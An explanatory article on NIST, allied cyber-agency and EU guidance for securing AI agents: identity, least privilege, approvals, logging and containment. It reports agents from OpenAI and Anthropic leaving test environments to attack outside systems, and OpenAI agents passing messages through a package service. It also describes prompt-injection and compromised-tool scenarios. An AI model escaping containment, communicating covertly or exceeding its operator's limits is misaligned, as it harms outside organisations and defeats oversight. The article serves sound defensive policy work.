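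Like a token, even a complete record of this kind wouldn't show why the agent sent the contract. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a NIST project could also track where prompts and other input came from. An investigator could then see, for example, that the agent had read an email with planted instructions just before it sent the contract.

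These answers suit agents that a company runs itself. A bank has little control over its customers' agents, and if a customer has shared a password with an agent, the bank may not be able to tell the two apart. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for a later stage. Agents on an employee's own computer are also difficult, because they often run with all the rights of that employee's account. NIST suggests constraining these agents with a sandbox or other software.

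### What NIST has finished

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published in February 2026, is a draft that consists largely of questions. One is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Another is what happens when an agent combines data from several sources, and whether the user may see the result. Both problems are unresolved, and both came up in the experiments with rules enforced outside the model.

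*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has since published a summary of them, though its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still lists the project as soliciting comments. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. NIST has also continued its blog series with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

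NIST is also planning control overlays, each of which adapts a selection of controls from its security catalogue, SP 800-53, to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposed overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents, among other uses. NIST (2026) outlined the series in January 2026, with the agent volume last. It aimed to publish drafts of the first two volumes by June 2026 and to finish all of them in 2027 if it had the resources. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated on 20 October, still lists the agent overlays only as proposals.

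The outline covers predictive AI, but it suggests how specific the agent overlays might be. Its entry on least privilege restates the principle that an organisation should give users, services and models only the access they need. NIST plans to add only explanatory discussion to 10 of the 11 existing controls used as examples. For the other, on vulnerability scanning, it would also recommend values for settings that organisations normally choose themselves. If the agent volume is similar, it will help a security team choose controls but leave most of the thresholds to the team.

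The AI Agent Standards Initiative is a programme of work rather than a document. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists the initiative's three aims: to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agents' security and identity. Any guidelines it produces will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

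In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and of ways to reduce the damage.

| NIST's work | Status in December 2026 |
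|---|---|
| Concept paper on agent identity | Draft; no practice guide yet |
| Overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems | Proposed; the series is due to be final in 2027 |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Continuing programme |
| Guidelines on protecting access tokens | Final, but not specific to agents |
| Key practices for training and testing agents | Published as version 1.0; voluntary |
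| Classification of attacks on agents | Draft, open for comment until 18 December |

The newer titles contain "super intelligence" or "SI" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 required US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with these terms. The guidance still applies to ordinary agents.

### Advice from Australia's cyber agency and its partners

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in four other countries gives very similar advice on identity. The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a registry, which is in effect an allowlist, since systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't registered. Delegations should expire and leave a record of who granted what, and no agent should be able to change its own permissions.

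One of their scenarios shows why a separate identity isn't enough. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The agent's identity mainly helps the attacker avoid suspicion, because the logs look normal when a trusted agent carries out every action. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage.

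The agencies are more cautious than NIST about what agents should be used for. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material. Booth and colleagues list possible uses that include analysing security data and deploying software, and NIST's standards initiative aims for wide adoption. Two American agencies, the NSA and CISA, helped write the joint guidance, so a company can find official American support for either position. On a strict reading of that guidance, the office agent shouldn't be searching confidential contracts.

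Guidance on human approval has a similar tension. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve high-impact actions, such as system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records, before they happen. They want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. NIST also expects people to have a role, but warns of approval fatigue, which it compares with attacks in which criminals send login notifications until the victim accepts one.

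Resets and deletions are rare enough for a person to review properly, but a coding agent may open dozens of outbound connections in an hour to install packages and read documentation. Anthropic's testers did poorly after many prompts, so requiring approval for every connection would probably add little protection. It seems better to put routine destinations on an allowlist and require approval only for new ones. NIST also mentions having the user approve a plan of the agent's actions in advance.

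The agencies want readable logs of every tool an agent uses, with no write access for the agents themselves. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, which would have stopped the patching agent in their hypothetical example from erasing the firewall logs. They admit that full logs of agents' work become very large and repetitive, which makes useful signals hard to find.

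### Practices for training and testing agents

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their ten practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although organisations that deploy such agents may also follow the practices. Several correspond closely to what went wrong in the summer. Network access should follow a strict allowlist where possible and go through a monitored gateway. Agents should communicate with one another only through intended channels, whereas OpenAI's agents left messages in the package service. Organisations should also assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, and verify containment before restarting agents after an incident.

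The agencies also define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these actions compromise the limits that its operator set. Harm to outsiders isn't necessary. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. The near-miss category is useful because recording such events gives an organisation a reason to follow up warning signs, such as the several that OpenAI's staff saw before the agents reached Hugging Face.

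The definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection, because the agencies treat an attacker's planted text as an instruction. If the office agent sends out a contract because an email told it to, the company has a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident. If the agent breaks its operator's limits and sends the same contract on its own initiative, that may be a control incident. The two events look the same in a mail log, so the company can classify them only if it has recorded what the agent read beforehand. The agencies want organisations to score the severity of incidents, but leave further work on the scores for later.

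### Which recommendations an assessor can test

The agencies largely agree on least privilege, human approval and logging, but most of their recommendations don't specify what counts as a pass. The table lists what an assessor could check.

| Recommendation | What an assessor can test | What the organisation must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Give an agent only the access its task needs | Whether the software refuses access that isn't on the agent's list | What the task needs |
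| Refuse unregistered agents | Whether a connection with an unregistered key fails | Which agents belong in the registry |
| Use short-lived, narrow credentials | Whether a credential expires on time and fails with other services | How long it may last |
| Require approval for high-impact actions | Whether the action waits for an answer | Which actions have a high impact |
| Keep comprehensive logs | Whether the agent can alter them, and whether a known action appears | What the logs must contain |
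| Use a strict network allowlist "where possible" | Whether a connection to an unlisted address fails | When an allowlist isn't possible |

Two companies could therefore both claim to follow the guidance while one issues credentials for ten minutes and the other for a year. The vagueness is partly justified, because a credential lifetime that suits a room-booking agent may be far too long for one that makes payments. But a company using the guidance in an assessment has to set its own limits. It might require that the room-booking agent's credentials expire after an hour and that staff can revoke them within five minutes, then test both.

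None of these checks would show whether the approvals work. An assessor can confirm that an agent waits for a person's answer before making a payment, but would need a test like Anthropic's, with planted requests, to learn whether that person notices a bad payment.

### The European Commission's questions

Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October 2026, the Commission had reportedly responded by asking the two companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

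Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies face no such consequences for ignoring NIST's advice.

Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't apply to these tests. The exclusion fits most of what OpenAI's agents did, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. It may not fit the activity of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, so the Commission would have to establish which model did what and whether that model was already on the market.

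The same article states that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as the temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The agents attacked real companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both meant to keep them inside a laboratory or simulation, so the lawyers' reading is plausible. Under that reading, the Act would apply least when developers switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, which is when outsiders depend most on the developer's network controls.
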